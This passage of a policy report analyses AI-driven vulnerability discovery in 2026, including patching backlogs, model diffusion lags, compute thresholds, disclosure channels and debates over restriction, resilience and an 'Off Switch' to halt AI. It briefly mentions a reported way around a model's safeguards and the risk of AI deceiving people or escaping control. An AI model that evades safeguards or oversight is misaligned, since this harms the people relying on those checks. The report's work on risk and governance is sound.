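The roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed in total, but Mozilla had fixed all 271 it found in Firefox 150.

Open-source software was harder to patch, because volunteers maintain much of it. In a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

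Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were recent, and its policy gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. It was probably undercounting patches, because maintainers don't always announce them. Maintainers also had too much work already, including many poor bug reports written by AI, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only finished patches, as seems likely, it leaves out the flaws that have gone unpatched longest. It is also a poor guide to how long maintainers need to fix hundreds of flaws at once, because a volunteer who can fix one flaw every two weeks needs 20 weeks to fix ten.

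The first reason can be checked against later figures. The table's May column comes from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and its November column comes from the current dashboard by Anthropic (2026). The table covers flaws of every severity, so the May column is not comparable with the 75 out of 530.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
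| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November, the 90 days had passed for every flaw reported before 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch. The low count is therefore only partly because many flaws were reported recently.

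Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 3 flaws a day while the number of reports rose by about 21 a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to deal with the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic sent no more.

That figure exaggerates the danger, because some of the reports are wrong. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for all of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes 34 reports sent to the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The maintainers rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had nine left to assess. But outside firms had confirmed the remaining 1,862 of the 5,087, and even if every known patch had fixed one of those, two-thirds of them would still be unpatched.

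Companies that fix their own code have been much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and suggests repairs, customers used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day in total. They didn't have to write a confidential report and wait for a volunteer to answer.

### What the critics counted

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, is much more critical of the project. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. This count is narrower than the dashboard's 629, but it also suggests slow progress. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited two of them.

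Two exploited flaws is fewer than expected by chance. Another VulnCheck researcher, quoted in CNA's *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages* (2026), counted 1,363 exploited flaws among about 100,000 published in 2026. At that rate, about six of Anthropic's 442 would have been exploited. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck suspects, or defenders may have fixed them in time. Many are also recent, so attackers may not have had long to try.

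In one of its objections, VulnCheck misreads about 1,650 entries marked as duplicates as evidence that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic had recorded twice. The duplicates therefore show that some of Anthropic's earlier totals were too high, and the company lowered three of them in November.

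Anthropic has since moved more of the checking to maintainers. On 8 October, it launched a scanner that lets them request a search of their own code and sort the results, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). This removes a bottleneck at Anthropic, where people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. But a project with one tired volunteer may just end up with the backlog instead.

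### How long the head start lasted

Mythos Preview, the model Glasswing's partners had, was unmatched for only a few weeks. Digital Watch reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including many in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without adequate safeguards. Less than three months later, and about five months after the April warning, the open-weight GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on one benchmark. GLM-5.3 alone does not fulfil the prediction about many companies, but one such model is enough for attackers.

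Anthropic wrote on 2 June that no developer it knew of had safeguards both strong and precise enough for a general release of a Mythos-class model. A week later, it released one to the public, Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The company avoided the need for precise safeguards by blocking almost everything. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the service passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. Glasswing's roughly 200 partners could use the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, under the name Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*).

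On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, and the company disabled them for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details. Anthropic believed that officials had heard of a way around the safeguards, and objected that the demonstration it reviewed revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. This is only Anthropic's side, but the company conceded that it expected someone to eventually find a method that defeated the safeguards in general, although thousands of hours of testing had found none. Such safeguards therefore delay misuse but do not prevent it permanently. The order also deprived defenders of Mythos 5. By October, they could apply for its successor, Mythos 5.1, through a programme with three levels of access.

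### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

OpenAI gave its warnings through the levels in its Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, a model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets from start to finish. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

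| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Treats GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High, as a precaution |
| 7 August | Says it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra is Critical |
| 1 September | Classifies Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Begins to release Astra, with its full hacking ability reserved for a small group |

The High level gave almost seven months' warning of the Critical one, which was long enough for OpenAI to prepare controls on its own model. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter rules, and the version it released to the public refuses advanced hacking requests. Seven months was far too short for a company that had to replace its old computers, and the August statement added only 25 days' notice.

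The levels also depend on how each company judges its own models. Anthropic's April description of Mythos Preview comes close to OpenAI's definition of Critical, but OpenAI did not apply that label to GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. A government that waited for OpenAI to declare a model Critical would have started to act nearly five months after Anthropic's warning.

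### October and November 2026

The strain on maintainers became public in October, when researchers used AI to build an attack on PHP, the language behind roughly 70% of websites. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, experts had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody had managed to make one work. Details leaked before a patch was ready. The maintainers announced the problem on 20 October and issued fixes the next day, but these did not at first cover older versions.

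The US National Security Agency (NSA) told website owners to install the fix immediately or go offline until they could. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* reports that the internet company Cloudflare then detected millions of attempted attacks. Nobody had built a defence in the 22 years since the suspicion arose, and once the attack worked, there was only about a day to build one. OpenAI had led the team that developed the fixes, so the same technology produced both the attack and part of the response.

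The same newsletter reports that a criminal used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies. This was one of several dangers in 2026 that became known through incidents rather than forecasts.

Large software companies did respond quickly. Microsoft fixed 1,411 flaws in October, more than in all of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026), largely because it was using AI to find them. Its customers then had to install the updates. Attackers were already using one of the flaws, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with it, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft squashed more bugs this month than in all of 2025* (2026).

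Hurried patching can cause failures of its own. In mid-November, failures hit Microsoft's email service, American air traffic, a large bank and an internal NSA network within six days. Experts quoted by CNA thought rushed patches were probably a major factor, because companies were installing emergency fixes within hours and without full testing. The evidence for this is thin. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) notes that officials have publicly linked only the NSA failure to patching a flaw found with AI. Microsoft blamed an earlier network upgrade and the bank a software bug. Still, an organisation trying to beat attackers can't reduce the lead time to zero without shortening its testing and accepting more failures of its own making.

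### Which defences fit

The next table compares lead times with the time available, which is taken from the diffusion lags of open-weight models. The biology rows use the general lag.

| Defence | Lead time | Time available | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one serious open-source flaw | About two weeks | 4 to 7 months | Yes |
| Patching every open-source flaw Anthropic had reported by November | Almost four years at the recent pace | 4 to 7 months | No |
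| Installing an urgent patch | Three days for US federal agencies under orders | Days or less once a flaw is public | Sometimes |
| Replacing old systems | At least six years for Windows 10 | 4 to 7 months | No |
| Updating DNA-screening software | Less than two years in the Microsoft case | 3 to 4 months, perhaps twice that | Only with an early start |
| Requiring all DNA sellers to screen | More than 15 years so far in the US | 3 to 4 months, perhaps twice that | No |
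| Vaccinating against a new virus | 11 months to a first authorised vaccine, two years to reach half the world | None, if work starts after the attack | No |

The Windows figure runs from October 2021, when Microsoft released Windows 11, to October 2027. Microsoft had planned to end extended support for Windows 10 in October 2026, but added a year because so many people were still using it. The vaccine figures come from COVID-19. Pfizer and BioNTech could move that fast because scientists had already spent years studying related viruses and developing the vaccine technology, so a vaccine for an unfamiliar pathogen could take longer.

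Installing patches quickly doesn't help against attackers who exploit a flaw before its patch exists. The security writer Nicole Perlroth, quoted in NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*, puts the average time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that attacks begin a week before the fix is available. This average can only include flaws that somebody exploited, a little over 1% of those published in 2026, but those flaws do the damage. A power company therefore needs protection that works whichever flaw the attacker uses. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help staff notice an intruder. Most organisations could introduce these measures within the four to seven months, though old equipment may not support them all.

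The slow defences can be ready in time only if people start them before the dangerous model exists. Companies can begin replacing their oldest control systems, and legislatures can require screening of DNA orders, without knowing which model or virus will pose the threat. Nobody can make the exact vaccine in advance, but governments can pay for research on families of viruses, keep factories ready and stockpile masks for the months before the first doses arrive.

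## Compute thresholds and warning systems in policy

Officials have to learn about a danger and pay for protection before anyone has proved it is needed, because some defences take a long time to put in place. The EU and the United States began by using compute thresholds to decide which developers had to report to them. They have done less to pass those reports on to the people who run power grids or screen DNA orders. Experts disagree about whether a warning should lead governments to adapt, restrict access or stop AI development.

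### What a threshold triggers

EU regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Heim and Koessler write that the developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against hackers. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers of open-weight models have the same duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

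These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

President Biden's 2023 executive order set the American threshold at 10^26 operations, and a lower one of 10^23 for biological models. Developers had to tell the government about current and planned training runs above these thresholds, describe how they protected their models' parameters, and share the results of red-team tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

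In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that also used a compute threshold. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the bill treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A narrower Californian law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York has passed a similar law with the same threshold.

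At Heim and Koessler's rental price, a training run at the EU threshold costs about $7 million, a tenth of the cost at the US threshold, so the EU's rules apply to much smaller companies. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, those runs pass the US threshold only about 20 months after the EU one.

### A number chosen in 2023

GPT-4 had already passed the EU's threshold when negotiators agreed on it in 2023. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief member states on a revision, which it can make without new legislation. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their companies. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, supported a revision that would also let developers contest a model's classification.

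By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). EU legislators amended the Act in July, postponing rules on AI in areas such as recruitment and credit to December 2027 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). They did not postpone the duties for the largest general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

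The EU's compute threshold now covers many models that are far behind the frontier and unlikely to show new capabilities. It also excludes Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download and that is about as capable as GPT-5, which is above the threshold, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The Commission can designate such a model individually once someone has identified it.

Heim and Koessler write that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold. Evidence that the covered models are harmless is a reason to raise it, and so are falling prices, which bring small companies within its reach. Toner distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets, and no single threshold can serve both. A threshold meant to give regulators early notice of new abilities should rise with the largest training runs, while one meant to cover every model that could help a novice make smallpox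 has to fall each year until it covers hobbyists.

The only practical compute threshold is one that rises over time. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (Transformer, 2024) proposes setting it just above the last generation of models. Regulators would have the next generation tested and raise the threshold if the tests found nothing dangerous. This works only if the tests reliably detect dangerous capabilities. For example, testing with a low token limit would have hidden models' ability to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, and a regulator might then have raised the threshold.

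Enforcement also requires staff. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its powers took effect. In late August 2026, the Commission asked companies for information about their safety measures, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 of them, about one for each member of the unit.

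### Scrutiny first, safeguards later

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use a compute threshold only to start an investigation. When a developer crosses it, the regulator learns that the model exists and the developer has to study its risks properly. Tests of the model then determine which safeguards it needs. The exception is that a regulator may require precautionary safeguards on the basis of compute alone, as long as the developer can remove them if they prove unnecessary.

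Compute suits this limited role because a compute threshold is hard to cheat. A developer who uses less compute to stay below it usually ends up with a weaker, less dangerous model. A threshold based on the number of users would come too late, because regulators can't count users until after a model's release. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reaches much the same conclusion, and also suggests that courts could treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen harm.

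This limited role partly answers Sara Hooker's doubts about compute as a proxy for risk, since a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold loses only some time and money on tests. According to Heim and Koessler's summary of her 2024 critique, Hooker also argued that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They recommend in response that regulators update the number and add other measures. The EU's record supports Hooker on this point, because its threshold has stayed the same for about three years while governments and experts asked for a revision. A fixed schedule for updates would meet her objection better than an unused power to revise the threshold.

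Changing the compute threshold can't solve the problem that reasoning models create. MIRI estimates that enough inference compute can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. A model just below the EU's threshold might then perform like one trained with almost 10^26 FLOP, even though its developer never had to notify anyone. *Transformer* suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or covering any model that is as capable as those above the threshold. It concedes that this capability clause is "a bit of a fudge". To apply the clause, regulators would have to find capable models without using the compute threshold as a filter. Counting inference is also awkward, because users decide how much inference compute to buy after the developer has filed its report.

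Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, since fine-tuning usually added little to the total and repeated measurements would be impractical. The EU counts compute from all training before release, including fine-tuning, and from producing synthetic data. GLM-5.3 supports the EU's approach, since its developer credited later training for the model's improvement. But if that training used little compute, the improvement would not have shown up in the EU's total either.

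Small models can do harm while far below any threshold, as Puri's study of fraud and propaganda showed. Heim and Koessler reply that other laws should deal with such cases and that most rules on AI should not depend on compute at all. *Transformer* adds that testing every model for dangerous abilities instead would ruin start-ups. Cost is no longer a strong objection for automated hacking tests. At AISI's average of about $10 an attempt, ten attempts at each of its 95 short tasks would cost $9,500, and testing all of the more than 5,000 open models that Puri analysed would cost about $48 million. A government could afford that, though staff time would add to the cost. Nobody could repeat a laboratory trial like Active Site's for thousands of models, so testers in biology still need a way to choose which models to test.

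### Who reports to whom

Officials can use a compute threshold to choose which developers to watch, but a power company won't learn about a dangerous AI capability unless somebody tells it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, designed a system for sharing this information in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). The institute modelled it on how security researchers report software flaws privately so that companies can fix them before criminals find out.

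A finder is anyone who discovers a dangerous capability, such as the developer, a hired tester, an independent researcher or a government institute. The finder reports to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government, who judges how serious the report is. The coordinator passes important reports to defenders, such as the agency responsible for that risk, other AI companies, cloud providers or sellers of synthetic DNA. The system is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public.

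The proposal describes a hypothetical case in which a developer finds, partway through a training run, that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who informs the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA repeats the test and alerts the National Security Council while the developer tightens its security. Federal agencies then use the model to find flaws in power, water and other systems so they can be patched. A year later, a hostile state builds an equally good model, and its attacks have very little effect.

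That ending depends on a year's lead and prompt repairs. Open-weight models have recently caught up on hacking in less than a year, and most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers during Project Glasswing still had no known patch after seven months. A coordinator would get the information to defenders sooner but would not give them more people to act on it.

Finders also have reasons to stay silent. A company may fear that officials will leak its trade secrets, and an employee may have signed a non-disclosure agreement. A researcher who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets could face prosecution for having them. The institute wants Congress to clarify the law and protect those who report. It also warns that companies unsure of what counts as dangerous may report everything to avoid liability and overwhelm the coordinator. For some dangers, including models that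 deceive people or act on their own, no agency is clearly responsible for responding.

The scheme is still a proposal, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* covers only American companies and law. The federal reporting duty the scheme was meant to strengthen ended when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order.

The EU already has a way for AI developers to provide forecasts. Developers can voluntarily sign its code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. In the chapter on safety and security, signatories agree to divide risks into tiers and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions.

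These estimates could be valuable, because developers know what they are training and AI company leaders have forecast recent progress better than outside experts. But the estimates go to the Commission's AI Office, and signatories don't have to publish them in full, so a hospital or power company may never see them. The AI Office could at least compare each estimate with the actual date to learn which companies' warnings to trust.

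Government testing institutes provide a third channel. At a summit in Britain in 2023, leading companies agreed to work towards letting the British institute test models before release. Access came slowly, and Bernardi and colleagues noted in 2024 that one reported reason was the difficulty of coordinating with institutes in several countries. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute later that year, and by 2026 both institutes were testing leading models such as GPT-5.5. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can decline to take part if it would rather not learn of its models' dangerous capabilities or disclose them.

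In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and an exemption from competition law that would let companies coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that much of what he wanted had been law in Europe since August 2025.

| Channel | What the recipient learns | Status in December 2026 |
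|---|---|---|
| EU notification above 10^25 FLOP | That a large model exists or is on its way | In force |
| EU code of practice | When the developer expects to reach a higher risk tier | In use, voluntary |
| Californian incident reports | That something has already gone wrong | In force |
| Testing institutes' agreements | What a model can do, often before release | In use, voluntary |
| US federal notification above 10^26 operations | That a large run is planned or under way | Revoked |
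| Coordinated disclosure | Which defenders need to act on a new capability | Proposal |

### Acting before there is proof

Any of these warnings will usually be uncertain. A simple rule for deciding whether to pay for a defence is to act if

p × L × s > C

where p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss it would cause, s is the share of that loss the defence would prevent, and C is the cost of the defence.

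Suppose there is a 5% chance of an attack that would cause $50 billion of damage, and a $400 million defence would prevent 30% of the damage. The expected benefit is 0.05 × $50 billion × 0.3, or $750 million, so the defence is worth buying even though the attack will probably never happen. Nobody could tell officials whether the chance is 5% or 10%, but they don't need to know, because the defence is worth buying at any probability above about 2.7%.

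Sometimes experts disagree too much for this to help. In the forecasts collected for Active Site's laboratory trial, a quarter of respondents put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. If such an outbreak cost $1 trillion and a defence prevented 30% of the loss, the expected benefit for that year would be at most $15 million by the first group's estimates and at least $3 billion by the second's. A government that gives every forecaster equal weight should use the average, which is at least 0.325% because a quarter of the answers were 1% or more and another quarter lay between the median of 0.3% and 1%. That makes the expected benefit at least $975 million. A 50% chance that the sceptics are right would halve the value of a defence, but the value becomes negligible only if officials are confident that the other forecasters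 are wrong.

The expected loss from waiting for better evidence depends on how long the defence takes to build. Suppose, as a best case for waiting, that after one year the government will know for certain whether the $50 billion attack is coming. It would then pay the $400 million only if the threat is real, which has a 5% chance, so it would spend $20 million on average.

| Choice | Share of the loss prevented | Average cost | Net benefit |
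|---|---|---|---|
| Build the defence now | 30% | $400 million | $350 million |
| Wait, with a defence that is quick to build | 30% | $20 million | $730 million |
| Wait, with a defence that arrives late | 10% | $20 million | $230 million |
| Spend $50 million on preparation, then wait | 25% | $70 million | $555 million |

Waiting is the best choice if the defence is quick to build, but a poor one if most of the damage happens before the defence is ready. In this example, waiting beats building now if the late defence still prevents at least about 15% of the loss. When the defence is slow, a government that waits for proof in effect accepts most of the damage. The last row shows a cheaper compromise for when early work, such as designing a vaccine factory or signing contracts for masks, shortens the lead time. The government then buys the expensive part only if the evidence becomes more worrying.

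False alarms are a normal result of following the rule. If a government received 20 independent warnings like this one and acted on all of them, it would spend $8 billion to prevent an expected $15 billion of damage. But there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 attacks would come, and the officials responsible would then have to justify spending $8 billion without having prevented any attack. If they lost their budget as a result, the next warning would be much less useful.

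Apart from the money spent, the harm from a false alarm depends on the response. A power company that patches its software or trains its staff is safer from human hackers even if the AI attack never comes. But if a developer withholds a model, legitimate researchers can't use it, and if governments stop AI development, everyone loses some of its benefits. More drastic responses therefore require more reliable warnings.

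### Restricting access

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to use warnings to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. They argue that a technology should spread freely if it mainly helps defenders, but that governments should limit it if it helps attackers cause catastrophes. They place AI for biological weapons and for attacks on infrastructure in the second group. A pathogen multiplies while scientists look for a treatment. Infrastructure companies may leave software unpatched for years because the equipment must run continuously or the supplier has gone out of business.

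Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls on chips, on model parameters and on what users can get from a model. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences that record every buyer and resale, inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be, and chips could be made to shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country. Developers would protect their parameters against terrorists and disloyal employees, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't think companies can keep out the best foreign intelligence services, and they consider the public release of a dangerous model a much greater risk than its theft by a superpower.

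Toner agrees with them about the danger but thinks long-term restriction would fail, because the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. She compares this to a world where the uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. Inspectors could begin with a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Chip controls can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from using eight chips in a basement.

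She therefore supports restrictions that gain time and wants governments to use it for defence. By 2025 she thought the buffer for known pathogens had begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating them. Active Site's trial later found no clear benefit in laboratory work, so the warning may have been premature. For measures such as disease monitoring, acting too early is better than acting too late, because they are useful in any epidemic.

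The measured lags support Toner's view of how long restrictions last. Four to seven months is too short to count as nonproliferation, and chip controls don't reach a model that fits on a home computer. Hendrycks and colleagues have the stronger case that repairs are slow, since thousands of open-source flaws remain unpatched. If both sides are right, restrictions are worth having when a defence needs only a few more months, but neither approach is enough when a defence takes years and starts late. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, especially if several dangers arrive at once.

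### Resilience without emergency powers

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, worry that to stop capable models from spreading, a government would have to control open-weight releases and perhaps research as well, and extend those controls as training became cheaper. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it responds to predicted harm, burdens people other than those who would cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A more extraordinary intervention needs a stronger justification.

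Kapoor and Narayanan take their historical examples mostly from software. The US government once restricted exports of encryption and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. For years, programs that find software flaws far faster than people can have also been freely available, and defenders have made good use of them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that teenagers could shut down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

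The encryption case is less reassuring about biology, where one successful attempt could cause a pandemic and there may be no rough period to learn from. For biology, they recommend screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. None of these measures requires knowing which AI model will be dangerous or when. False alarms do little harm here, so the high bar they set for restrictions needn't delay this work.

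They acknowledge that the main weakness of their plan is that resilience requires legislators, agencies, companies and local governments to cooperate, which they think the American government is bad at. An executive order aimed at a few AI companies is easier. The slow progress on DNA screening supports their view and suggests that resilience could take longer than the time available.

### The capacity to halt

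In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI's governance team doubt that defence can keep up in every field, since they think some technologies, including biological weapons, are much easier to use for attack than to defend against. They worry more about losing control of AI than about misuse, and Toner agrees that her strategy offers little protection against loss of control. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to monitor frontier AI development and stop it on demand. They expect the world will eventually need to use it for a long halt.

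They compare this with three other futures. In one, the US government races to build advanced AI itself. In another, private companies keep developing it under light regulation. In the last, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage, much as Hendrycks and colleagues propose for rival superpowers.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
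| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements of the risk in each scenario. They acknowledge that an Off Switch would be hard to build and would delay the benefits of AI, and that it is not a complete strategy.

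Hendrycks and colleagues object that countries would not keep a promise to stop. Armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a halt, and without a way to check on rivals, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This objection is strong against a voluntary pause but weaker against an Off Switch, because monitoring is a large part of what Barnett and Scher want to build before any halt. Toner also considers it possible to track the large training clusters used at the frontier. But the monitoring has to exist before the warning arrives, and a halt does not affect models that people have already downloaded. If the dangerous capability is a few months from spreading, governments still need the defences.

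### Adapting again and again

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle that a society has to repeat. The society identifies and forecasts a risk, chooses responses, implements them, measures whether they work, and then assesses the risk that remains. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this, so a country that forecasts risks well but has nobody to act on the forecasts is not resilient in this sense.

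They divide the responses by when each one interrupts the harm. A government can make an attack on a power grid less likely by cooperating with other countries to catch attackers (avoidance). The power company can find and repair flaws in its systems so that an attempt fails (defence). If the power does go out, backup generators keep hospitals running, and engineers who have practised restarting the grid can restore it sooner (remedy).

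These responses need different kinds of warning. To repair flaws in time, a company needs to know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. A hospital can install a generator without knowing whether an AI model, a foreign army or a storm will cause a blackout, so remedies are the safest investment when forecasts are poor. But each remedy helps with only some kinds of harm, and a generator, for example, does nothing to stop an epidemic.

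Information for the cycle comes from compute reports before a model exists, from tests before its release, and from usage data and incident reports afterwards. The earlier sources leave more time to respond but are less specific. In one case, two American research agencies expected AI to become good at finding software flaws, so they invested in hardening infrastructure.

Bernardi and colleagues expect difficulty in the last stage of the cycle, when people carry out their decisions. For example, society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They recommend that AI companies release frontier models in stages to leave more time to adapt, and that governments and philanthropists fund adaptation specifically, including exercises in which experts look for weaknesses AI could exploit.
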